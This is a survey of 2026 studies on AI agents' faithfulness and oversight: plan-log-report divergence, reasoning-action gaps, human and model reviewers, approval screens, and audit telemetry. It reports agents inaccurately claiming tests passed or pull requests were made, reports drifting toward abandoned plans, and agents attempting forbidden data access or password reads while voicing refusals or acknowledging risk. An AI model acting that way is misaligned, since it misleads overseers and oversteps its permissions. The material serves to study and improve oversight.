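A session can leave three records: the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls, and the closing report it wrote for the developer. To compare them, the researchers reduced each to a sequence of actions of six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Software sorted the tool calls by name and command. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, split the plans and reports into steps and claims, which software sorted by keyword. If a claim named a file or command, a rule matched it to the first log entry containing that name. The language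 model judged the claims that the rules couldn't place, about half of all claims.

Three of the measures were

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / |L|

Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

P is the plan, L is the log, R is the report, and |P| is the number of steps in P. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in two sequences, even if other steps come between them.

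Suppose the refund agent had planned to look up the order, check the policy and escalate, and its closing message said "I looked up your order and refunded 180 euros." With tool names as the steps, the sequences are:

```
P: lookup_order, policy_search, escalate_to_human
L: lookup_order, policy_search, issue_refund
R: lookup_order, issue_refund
```

Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. The report leaves out one of three actions, so omission is also 1/3. Repair is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, and the negative value means the report fits the log better than it fits the plan. If the message had instead described the agent as looking up the order and passing it to a colleague, repair would be 2/2 − 1/2 = +1/2, because the report would describe the abandoned plan.

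In the real sessions, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 percent of their planned steps. That share didn't predict whether developers later changed the agent's code, so a reviewer shouldn't treat a departure from the plan as a sign of bad work. On average, reports mentioned about one action in eleven (an omission score of 0.906). Repair was positive in 38.7 percent of sessions and rose with divergence (a rank correlation of 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents depart from their plans, their reports drift back towards the plan.

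The omission figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. Each claim could match only one action, so "I updated all twelve tests" would count as covering one action. The median report had four claims and the median log had 59 actions, so a report of that length could cover at most 7 percent of such a log. The researchers also had a language model reconstruct each log from the report alone. The median score was 0.14 out of 1, but even a list of four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a 59-action log. Which actions a report omits matters more to a reviewer than how many. If a report on the refund left out policy_search, the reviewer would not learn from it that the agent had retrieved the approval rule.

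The correlation between repair and divergence follows partly from their formulas. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the report also shares with the log anything it shares with the plan, so repair can't be above zero. More generally, repair can't exceed divergence × |P| / |R|, a limit that rises with divergence whatever the report contains. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but this doesn't remove the dependence. They could have tested for it by swapping reports between sessions and checking how much of the correlation remained.

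The clearest evidence comes from individual claims that a person checked against the log. One report contained the claim "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another contained the claim that the agent had created a pull request (a proposal to merge new code), when it had only inspected existing work. The reviewer found support for 36 of 99 claims. The sample covered only claims that the matching rules couldn't place, and the researchers balanced it across the language model's verdicts, so this result isn't an error rate for reports in general.

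### From reasoning to conclusion to action

An agent's action may disagree with its reasoning because the agent draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasoning, or because it reaches a conclusion and then does something else. Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated these two cases using poker, where software can calculate a reference action for every decision.

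Wang tested whether agents' actions matched their conclusions by having them write a line stating their decision just before the machine-readable action. The two conflicted in only 0.7 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. But when a program inferred the decision from phrases such as "should raise", the apparent conflict rate was 26.4 percent for Haiku and 22.0 percent for Gemini. The program used the last such phrase it found, but agents often mention actions they don't intend to take, so it would classify "I should refund, although I could escalate" as a decision to escalate.

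Crude extraction can therefore make agents look far less consistent than they are. The low mismatch rates show that these agents carry out the decisions they announce, but not that the preceding reasoning affected those decisions, because an agent that has just written "raise" only has to repeat the word.

The step from reasoning to conclusion was less reliable. Agents had to estimate their equity (roughly, their chance of winning) and the pot odds (the share of the final pot they would have to pay to stay in). They then restated and applied a rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one example, Haiku gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. Its equity was above the 0.217 threshold for raising, but Haiku called because it judged the hand to be marginal.

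Haiku misapplied its own stated rule in this way in about 11 percent of 1,928 decisions, while DeepSeek did so in about 3 percent. All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications were more cautious than the rule required. The rule itself may explain some of this asymmetry, since any departure from an instruction to raise is more cautious. In a further test, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9 to 6.8 percent, which supports Wang's view that qualitative doubts were overriding the rule.

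The refund agent could make the same kind of error by writing "Refunds above 100 euros need approval. This refund is 180 euros. Decision: refund." Software that checked only whether the call matched the decision would find no problem, but a reviewer who compared the decision with the reasoning would see that the stated rule couldn't justify the refund.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, studied agents that operate phones by reading screenshots. Each step in their tests had a known correct action. Their exact match (EM) measure is 1 if the agent took that action, and ground-truth alignment (GTA) is 1 if its reasoning implied that action. If the correct action for the headphones is to escalate, there are four possible outcomes:

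| Action implied by the reasoning | Actual call | GTA | EM | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | Escalate | 1 | 1 | Both right |
| Escalate | Refund | 1 | 0 | Execution gap |
| Refund | Escalate | 0 | 1 | Reasoning gap |
| Refund | Refund | 0 | 0 | Both wrong |

Across six models and three benchmarks, execution gaps occurred in 2.3 to 21.8 percent of steps and reasoning gaps in 2.1 to 10.6 percent. Execution gaps were more common in 14 of the 18 model-benchmark combinations. On a benchmark of Chinese apps, for instance, GUI-Owl-7B's reasoning implied the correct action in 79.9 percent of steps, but the model took that action in only 61.0 percent.

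These numbers depend on a second model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which the researchers used to predict the action that each piece of reasoning implied. The model also received the screenshot and any earlier steps, so it could sometimes have predicted the correct action even when the reasoning was vague. That would make the reasoning look better than it was and inflate the execution gap. The model's predictions matched human judgements in 77 to 94 percent of cases, so its error rate was comparable to many of the gaps it measured. Its accuracy may also be overstated, because the researchers dropped cases where the two annotators disagreed or couldn't decide.

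Strict matching also counted small differences as reasoning gaps. In one example, the agent reasoned that it should tap the back button in the corner of an app, but it pressed the phone's own back button instead. Dong and colleagues counted this as a gap even though both actions were meant to go back. A shop would have less trouble telling issue_refund from escalate_to_human. However, it would need another measure for cases where the reasoning and the call are both wrong, because the two agree in some of those cases and not in others.

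### Refusals and warnings beside forbidden calls

The most worrying mismatches are those in which an agent's text sounds responsible while its tool calls break a rule. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools in areas such as finance, law and medicine, then tried to get them to retrieve protected data. Two of their measures concern text that accompanies a forbidden call:

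GAP = the final message refuses the request, without revealing protected personal data, and the agent attempted a forbidden call

RAD = the reasoning acknowledges a risk, and the agent attempted a forbidden call

RAD stands for "risk-acknowledged departure". Suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 requests for large refunds without approval, and the agent pays 40 of them. In 10 of those 40 runs, it ends by saying it can't make refunds above 100 euros, so the GAP rate is 10 percent. In 30 of the 40, it mentions the approval rule in its reasoning, so the RAD rate is 30 percent. If the agent also refuses 15 other requests without paying, it has paid in 10 of the 25 runs where it refused, or 40 percent.

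Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 GAP cases in about 4,500 runs, even though the prompt in those runs told the models to check that an action was authorised. Every model produced some of these cases. When the prompt instead encouraged tool use, 79 percent of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

The message scored for GAP comes after the tool calls, so an agent may have retrieved the data, recognised that it was sensitive and then declined to pass it on, rather than refusing first and acting anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but argue that the call itself is the violation. A reviewer therefore can't take a refusal in the final message as evidence that the agent didn't retrieve the data.

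RAD addresses why an agent acted more directly because it concerns the agent's reasoning. The researchers treat it as exploratory because it relies on ten fixed text patterns and works only for models with readable reasoning. In a separate keyword analysis, they classified 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs as acknowledging a risk and then acting anyway, but they didn't measure the classifier's accuracy.

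In one run, Claude recognised that the prompt was trying to manipulate it and wrote that it should not help bypass security measures. It then reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, and tried to read four passwords and keys. That reasoning could be its true reason for going ahead, even though the attempt seems to contradict what it had written earlier. Similarly, the refund agent might write that the payment needs approval but that the payment system will block it if approval is missing. A reviewer could then rule out that the agent had missed the rule, but could not conclude that its stated reason was false.

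RAD and similar measures depend on reasoning text that shows what the model is doing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning text had become less useful for monitoring.

### Locating a failure

A reviewer may also want to know where a run went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues studied this using 50 runs from TAU-bench Airline, which simulates an airline's customer service, and 33 from AssistantBench, which involves finding information on the web. GPT-5 read each run without being told the outcome and marked whether the agent had violated each of six requirements. For TAU-bench, the researchers trained a simple model to predict success from the six marks and used SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, to measure how much each mark contributed to the prediction. Unlike AgentSHAP, this method didn't rerun the agent.

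The results for TAU-bench were as follows:

| Requirement | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs | Mean SHAP contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions fit the user's intent | 63% | 42% | 0.473 |
| Keeps track of the task's state | 53% | 19% | 0.422 |
| Calls tools correctly | 32% | 45% | 0.415 |
| Chooses suitable tools | 26% | 29% | 0.122 |
| Notices and recovers from errors | 68% | 68% | 0.115 |
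| Follows a coherent plan | 21% | 13% | 0.090 |

Losing track of the task's state, for example by relying on outdated information, was the violation most strongly associated with failure. Incorrect tool calls also had a high SHAP value, but they were more common in successful runs. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these were often minor errors the agent could recover from.

The study concludes that checking individual runs located failures better than attribution did, but the comparison put attribution at a disadvantage. SHAP received only six yes-or-no values per run, with no information about when anything happened, so it couldn't have located a faulty step.

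The study also doesn't show how often the marks located the actual cause of a failure, because it compared them with the runs' outcomes and not with an independent record of where each run went wrong. Failure to recover from errors, for example, was equally common in failed and successful runs, so finding it in a failed run doesn't explain why the run failed. The reported counts also conflict, since one table lists 28 successes and 22 failures on TAU-bench but the percentages above fit 31 and 19.

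The AssistantBench results are weaker still, because only two runs succeeded. Poor tool choice appeared in 48 percent of the failed runs and in neither of the successful ones. Even if successful runs had the same 48 percent risk, there would be a 27 percent chance that neither showed the problem.

### How reliable the labels are

Most of these studies rely on software or a language model to label what happened in a run. To check the labels, researchers compare them with human judgements, often using Cohen's kappa:

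κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In their check of 99 claims, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the language model and the human reviewer agreed on 55, so pₒ is 0.556. The human judged 36.4 percent of the claims supported, and the model judged 66.7 percent supported. Chance agreement is therefore

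pₑ = 0.364 × 0.667 + 0.636 × 0.333 = 0.455

which gives κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185. The model was also biased, since 37 of the 44 disagreements were cases where it accepted a claim that the human rejected. The researchers reported its overall estimate of unsupported claims, 35.3 percent, but drew no conclusions from it. Their plan extraction did better. In a sample of 171 extracted steps, 138 were really in the agent's text.

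Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, studied whether agents had verified their work, which matters for judging many of the reasons agents give. Their agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong answer 15 percent of the time. The software recorded a verification whenever an agent repeated an earlier calculation.

This label agreed with a human reviewer in 67 of 81 runs, or 83 percent, but κ was only 0.29. The reviewer found genuine verification in six runs, so software that always assigned "no verification" would have agreed in 75. Most disagreements arose because the software counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop.

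The reviewer could see the automatic labels and had chosen which runs to examine, so the researchers also asked two people to label 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing those labels. These annotators agreed with each other no better, with a κ of 0.29. The sample is small, but the result suggests that better software alone wouldn't solve the problem, because people disagree about what counts as verification in a run record. If the refund agent claimed to have "verified the damage", two reviewers could read the same log and reach different conclusions unless the shop had defined what verification requires.

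The experiment also showed that agents don't always use the results they receive. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6 without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. Across the eight models, such silent corrections made up 10 to 85 percent of the cases in which the software could determine how the model had handled a wrong result. These shares are approximate because the software used key phrases to detect whether a model had noticed the error.

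The agents behaved differently on chemistry questions, where they had to retrieve values they couldn't easily work out themselves. They used the wrong retrieved value in 681 of 702 such cases. A tool result in the log may therefore have determined the next step or had no effect on it, depending on the task.

### What a mismatch proves and a match does not

The refund agent might say it paid because a manager had approved the refund. If the run record is complete and contains no approval, this reason is wrong, because an approval that never happened can't have caused the payment. The agent might have mistakenly treated the refund as approved, but then the correct explanation would be that mistake. Some mismatches are less decisive, such as a departure from an earlier plan, which may only mean that the agent revised the plan.

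A match shows only that the stated facts fit the record, not that they influenced the agent, as with the 30-day limit. Similarly, an agent's reasoning can recommend the action it takes without affecting the call, because the customer's message could have shaped both. Only rerunning the agent with the suspected cause or the reasoning changed could show whether it influenced the call.

A mismatch with the record is stronger evidence about a reason's faithfulness than a match, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent gives 400 reasons, of which 200 are faithful. All the faithful reasons match the record, but so do 180 of the unfaithful ones, because the model can draw on the same record to write something plausible. Of the 380 reasons that match, 200 are faithful, or 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent for all reasons. The 20 that don't match are all unfaithful.

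Labelling errors weaken this last result. If the software wrongly reports a mismatch for 5 percent of the reasons that match, it will flag 10 faithful reasons and 9 unfaithful ones along with the 20 real mismatches. About a quarter of the flagged reasons would then be faithful, so a reviewer should read the relevant part of the log before rejecting any of them.

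## Experiments with human and AI reviewers

Showing staff the agent's stated reason before they approve a refund helps only if it makes them better at telling bad refunds from good ones. Several experiments from 2026 measured how well people and language models catch agents' mistakes. Some varied the account of the agent's work that reviewers saw, while others observed how people checked the work without varying the account.

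### Reviewing a finished run

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web, runs code and edits files. It shows users its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

The first study observed participants as they oversaw an agent running three tasks at once: adding a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find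 the youth price and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none found the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Since everyone saw the same kind of trace, the study can't show whether people would have done better or worse without it.

The second study varied the presentation by giving participants one of three summaries alongside the full trace. The participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. The flowchart showed the main actions as linked boxes, and the citation summary was a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and assumptions the agent had made. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand, but if the agent wrongly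 claimed in its trace that it had met a requirement, they repeated the claim.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

Each summary had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. Participants also spent the most time on the specification. Their comments are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Others took the supporting evidence on the screen as a sign that the answer was right. A flowchart of the refund run would also look reasonable, because the agent looked up the order, searched the policy and then paid the refund.

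For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited 12 new participants and built an interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement highlighted the text and screenshots that supported it. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser to check it. The researchers rotated the tasks between the two interfaces, so the comparison is fairer than the second study's.

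| Measure | Original trace | Redesigned interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The researchers found no meaningful effect on accuracy. The standardised difference was 0.18, with a 95 percent interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss or a large gain. The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the original trace.

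The change in confidence could matter more in practice. With the original trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than a right one, so a company could have sent the cases they were unsure about to a second reviewer. This difference disappeared with the redesigned interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed, since they appeared even where the agent had wrongly claimed success. The study had so few participants that the size of this effect is very uncertain.

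### Checks that miss the defect

Reviewers can also check a lot without checking what matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they had stopped checking its work and didn't realise it until something went visibly wrong, such as the AI citing an article that didn't exist.

The researchers then had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a defect that the checks didn't detect. The study varied how visible the defects were but not how the agent explained its work, so it shows how people oversee agents but not whether explanations help them.

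Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the mandatory automatic check, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to check it. But these checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those the participant didn't recognise what it meant.

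One task asked for code to add up a member's charges, and the silent defect was that the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, a reviewer of the headphones refund could confirm the delivery date and the damage policy without comparing the amount with the approval limit. If the stated reason cites the damage and the deadline, the reviewer may be more likely to check only those.

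Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This result is tentative because only six people contributed to the second figure and some defects were much harder to find than others. If it holds, staff who mostly see correct refunds will be least attentive when a bad one arrives.

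### Sensitivity and decision criterion

A reviewer can catch more bad calls by getting better at recognising them, or simply by rejecting more calls of every kind. Signal detection theory provides separate measures for the two. Let H be the share of bad calls that the reviewer rejects, known as the hit rate, and F the share of good calls that the reviewer rejects, known as the false-alarm rate. Then

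d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells bad calls from good ones. The decision criterion, c, is negative when the reviewer leans towards rejecting calls and positive when they lean towards approving them.

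Suppose three members of staff each review 100 refunds that break the rules and 100 that don't:

| Reviewer | Bad refunds rejected | Good refunds rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Ben | 93 | 31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Carla | 93 | 7 | 2.95 | 0.00 |

Ben and Carla catch the same number of bad refunds. But Ben is no better than Anna at telling good refunds from bad, and catches more than she does only because he is more suspicious. He also makes more mistakes overall, 38 compared with her 32. If the shop gave its staff explanations and then counted only the bad refunds they stopped, it couldn't tell whether the explanations had made them better at telling good refunds from bad, like Carla, or just more suspicious, like Ben.

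### Language models as reviewers

Companies also use language models to review agents' work, because agents produce it faster than people can read it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used signal detection theory to test how a description of an agent's procedure affects such reviewers. They built 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that must meet several criteria, such as price, food and service. In half the trials, the recommended restaurant violated one criterion. The reviewing model saw the request, the candidates, the recommendation and excerpts from customer reviews. When there was a violation, the excerpts always included the one that revealed it.

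Between trials, the researchers changed only the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation, and whether each excerpt had a label with the name of the restaurant it described. They generated the accounts from templates, so the accounts did not record any real procedure. At the most elaborate level, the account of a wrong recommendation included a false claim that the assistant had specifically checked the violated criterion. Five models made 4,551 usable judgments. These are the pooled results for excerpts without labels:

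| Account of the procedure | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Walkthrough of every criterion | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walkthrough with an extra claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The elaborate accounts led the models to reject more of the correct recommendations, but didn't fool them into accepting wrong ones. Across all trials, each step up in detail multiplied the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by 1.44. Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts shifted the models' decision criterion and left their sensitivity intact.

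The evidence for the shift towards rejection is strong, but the evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker. When models catch almost every wrong recommendation, d′ depends heavily on the few they miss. The models missed 1.4 percent of wrong recommendations (about 4 out of 285) without an account, and none with a detailed account. If they had missed the same four again, d′ would have fallen to about 1.9, and detailed accounts would have appeared to make models worse at telling good work from bad.

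The effect also varied by model. With unlabelled excerpts, Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58 percent of correct recommendations when it saw no account and 96 percent when it saw the most elaborate one. The increases were much smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 (from 22 to 30 percent) and Opus 4.7 (from 26 to 37 percent). Qwen3-Next-80B was almost equally confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) and when it rightly accepted one (94.9), so a company could not have used its confidence to find its mistakes.

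About 60 percent of the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct work were that an excerpt didn't make clear which restaurant it described. When the researchers tested this by labelling the excerpts, the complaint disappeared, and Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate on the most detailed accounts fell from 96 to 65 percent. The missing labels had caused many of the rejections. But even with labels, three of the five models rejected more correct work as the accounts became more detailed, in some cases because they treated a criterion as violated when no excerpt confirmed it.

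Extra suspicion is more worthwhile when the agent is wrong more often. If half of 1,000 items are flawed, a detailed account prevents 7 misses and causes 105 extra false alarms. Chen and colleagues calculate that this is worthwhile only if a miss is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 20 of 1,000 refunds were bad, a detailed account would, at the same rates, prevent 0.28 misses and cause about 206 extra false alarms, so a miss would have to be more than 700 times as harmful.

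These results seem to contradict those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose participants accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. The difference may come from the tasks rather than from whether the reviewer was a person or a model. Chen and colleagues put the decisive evidence on the screen in every trial, whereas Magentic-UI's reviewers often had to search for it, and some of it was missing. Nobody tested people on the restaurant tasks or asked the models to find a concealed error.

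### Approval fatigue

People who use agents at work often don't read what they are shown, unlike reviewers in a laboratory. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They did not vary the explanations or the permission requests, and all their results are self-reported.

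Just under half of respondents (47.7 percent) said they read permission requests carefully, while a third said they skim them and a fifth approve them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. These figures probably understate the problem, since people may not notice or admit that they have stopped reading. Still, about three quarters said they check more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected.

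Longer explanations may go unread for the same reason. Two thirds of respondents said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or record of steps, but 42.1 percent said they sometimes cut this short or skip it because of time, fatigue or too much information. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93 percent approval rate for permission requests among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A rate that high makes past approvals poor evidence of what users want, and the researchers warn developers against treating them as a stable preference. The rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests may be harmless.

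*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with time. The position paper draws on decades of automation research showing that operators who rarely have to intervene lose the skills and awareness they need to do so. It points out that someone approving an agent's actions has to follow its plan, judge each step as an expert would and anticipate its consequences, often while trying to get their own work done. Rules that require human oversight barely address whether anyone can do this at every decision.

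One response is to let people decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day on which an agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second group relied on automated review by a model. A third group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

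The standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that the agent carried out in this group, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15.

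The three conditions differed in several ways, so Yan can't say which feature caused the difference in results. But the study shows that sorting actions by their consequences isn't enough to make people stop the bad ones. If the shop's staff set "spend money" to "ask", they would still have to recognise the unapproved refund when the request appeared.

### Showing consequences instead of motives

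Researchers disagree about whether explanations make people rely too much on AI. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for a view that reconciles the two sides, which is that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make the AI's conclusion easier to verify. A busy reviewer will probably trust an explanation that takes ten minutes to check, but may well check one that takes ten seconds.

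The 2026 experiments partially support this view. Labels that let models match evidence to restaurants considerably reduced false alarms. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, linking requirements to screenshots helped people catch errors faster, but they didn't catch more errors and were more confident when they missed one. Easy-to-use links help reviewers check the claims an interface lists, but can distract them from what it leaves out.

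Hossain and colleagues therefore designed an approval screen that doesn't rely on the agent's account of itself. They were concerned with actions that look harmless alone but break a rule in combination with earlier ones. Suppose the refund agent split the payment into two refunds of 90 euros, although the 100-euro limit applies to the total for each order. A request to approve the second refund would look acceptable, and a stated reason about cracked headphones would reveal nothing wrong. A screen that followed the researchers' design might show:

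```
Rule:         Refunds above 100 EUR per order: a human must approve.
Action:       issue_refund, order 4471, 90 EUR
Consequence:  The agent has already refunded 90 EUR on this order.
              This payment would bring the total to 180 EUR.
Evidence:     [open first refund]  [open order record]
```

The screen quotes the original rule and shows the exact action from the recorded events. A single statement combines the action with the relevant history and links to the evidence. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide whether it is one.

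The researchers tested this with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions using one of four screens. Half the requests broke the user's rules. The last two columns apply the formulas for d′ and c to the pooled counts, with a rejected unsafe request as a hit:

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
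| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| User's rules and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

With more information, reviewers became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. They also became less inclined to approve any request, which is why they approved slightly fewer legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising the same facts by consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The shop would therefore have good reason to add the rule and the exact amount to its approval screen, but less reason to prefer a consequence statement to a log.

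The consequence screen did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they used the screen or the log. The researchers also wrote a monitoring program to find the consequences automatically. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. A reviewer who trusted the screen might be more likely to approve the violations the program missed, just as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants may have trusted the green check marks. Hossain and colleagues call for a test with deliberately wrong summaries.

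The shop may not need a person to spot the problem when software can apply the rule. When the researchers let the monitor block actions that it flagged or couldn't assess, Llama-3.1-8B carried out an unsafe action in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52. It also completed four fewer of the 120 legitimate runs. Staff could then spend their time on questions that the software can't answer, such as whether the customer's photo shows a cracked headphone.

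The study didn't test the effect of adding the agent's own reason to any of the four screens, so it can't establish that showing consequences works better than showing motives. The shop could test this by giving all its reviewers the rule, the amount and the approval status, and half of them the stated reason as well. The test should include some rule-breaking refunds with persuasive reasons, and few enough bad refunds that reviewers get used to approving. A higher d′ would mean the reason helped staff tell good refunds from bad, while an unchanged d′ and a higher c would mean it only made them more willing to pay.

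## Justifications that can be checked against a record

A reviewer can decide whether the refund agent was allowed to pay without knowing whether its stated reason was faithful, because the approval rule depends only on the amount and the approval. Software can check both against the run record. Developers can also have code choose the action from stated criteria, so that those criteria determine the call. Either approach works only if the record contains the right facts and nobody has altered them.

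### What standard telemetry records

Many companies collect run records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI include an operation called execute_tool. In the version current in late 2025, the refund would have produced a record like this:

```
gen_ai.operation.name        execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name             issue_refund
gen_ai.tool.call.id          c3
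gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   {"order_id": "4471", "amount_eur": 180}
gen_ai.tool.call.result      "refund completed"
```

The last two fields were opt-in, so a shop that kept the default settings would have recorded a refund but not its amount. Other fields covered the tool's type, its description and any error, but none covered the reason for the call or the authority behind it. Developers could add their own fields, though two companies would probably name them differently. The conventions still had "Development" status at that time, so the names could change.

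### Comply, violate or undecidable

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) work out what a record must contain before anyone can judge a run from it. They consider only policies that software can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval. Checking a record against such a policy gives one of three verdicts: comply, violate or undecidable. Under the shop's rule, the agent may issue a refund only if it is at most 100 euros or a human has already approved it.

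| What the record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A refund of 180 euros, and a manager's approval a minute earlier | Comply |
| A refund of 180 euros and no approval, in a system that records every approval | Violate |
| A refund of unknown amount, and no approval | Undecidable |

The second verdict depends on the system recording every approval. The log of the headphones case contains no approval, but a manager could have given one by phone. Nian and colleagues concede that their measure of coverage can't distinguish a phase of a run that never happened from one that the system failed to record. They suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open. The shop could have its approval system write an entry for every refund above the limit, even if only to record that nobody asked for approval. The agent shouldn't write this entry, because it could report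 an approval that it never received.

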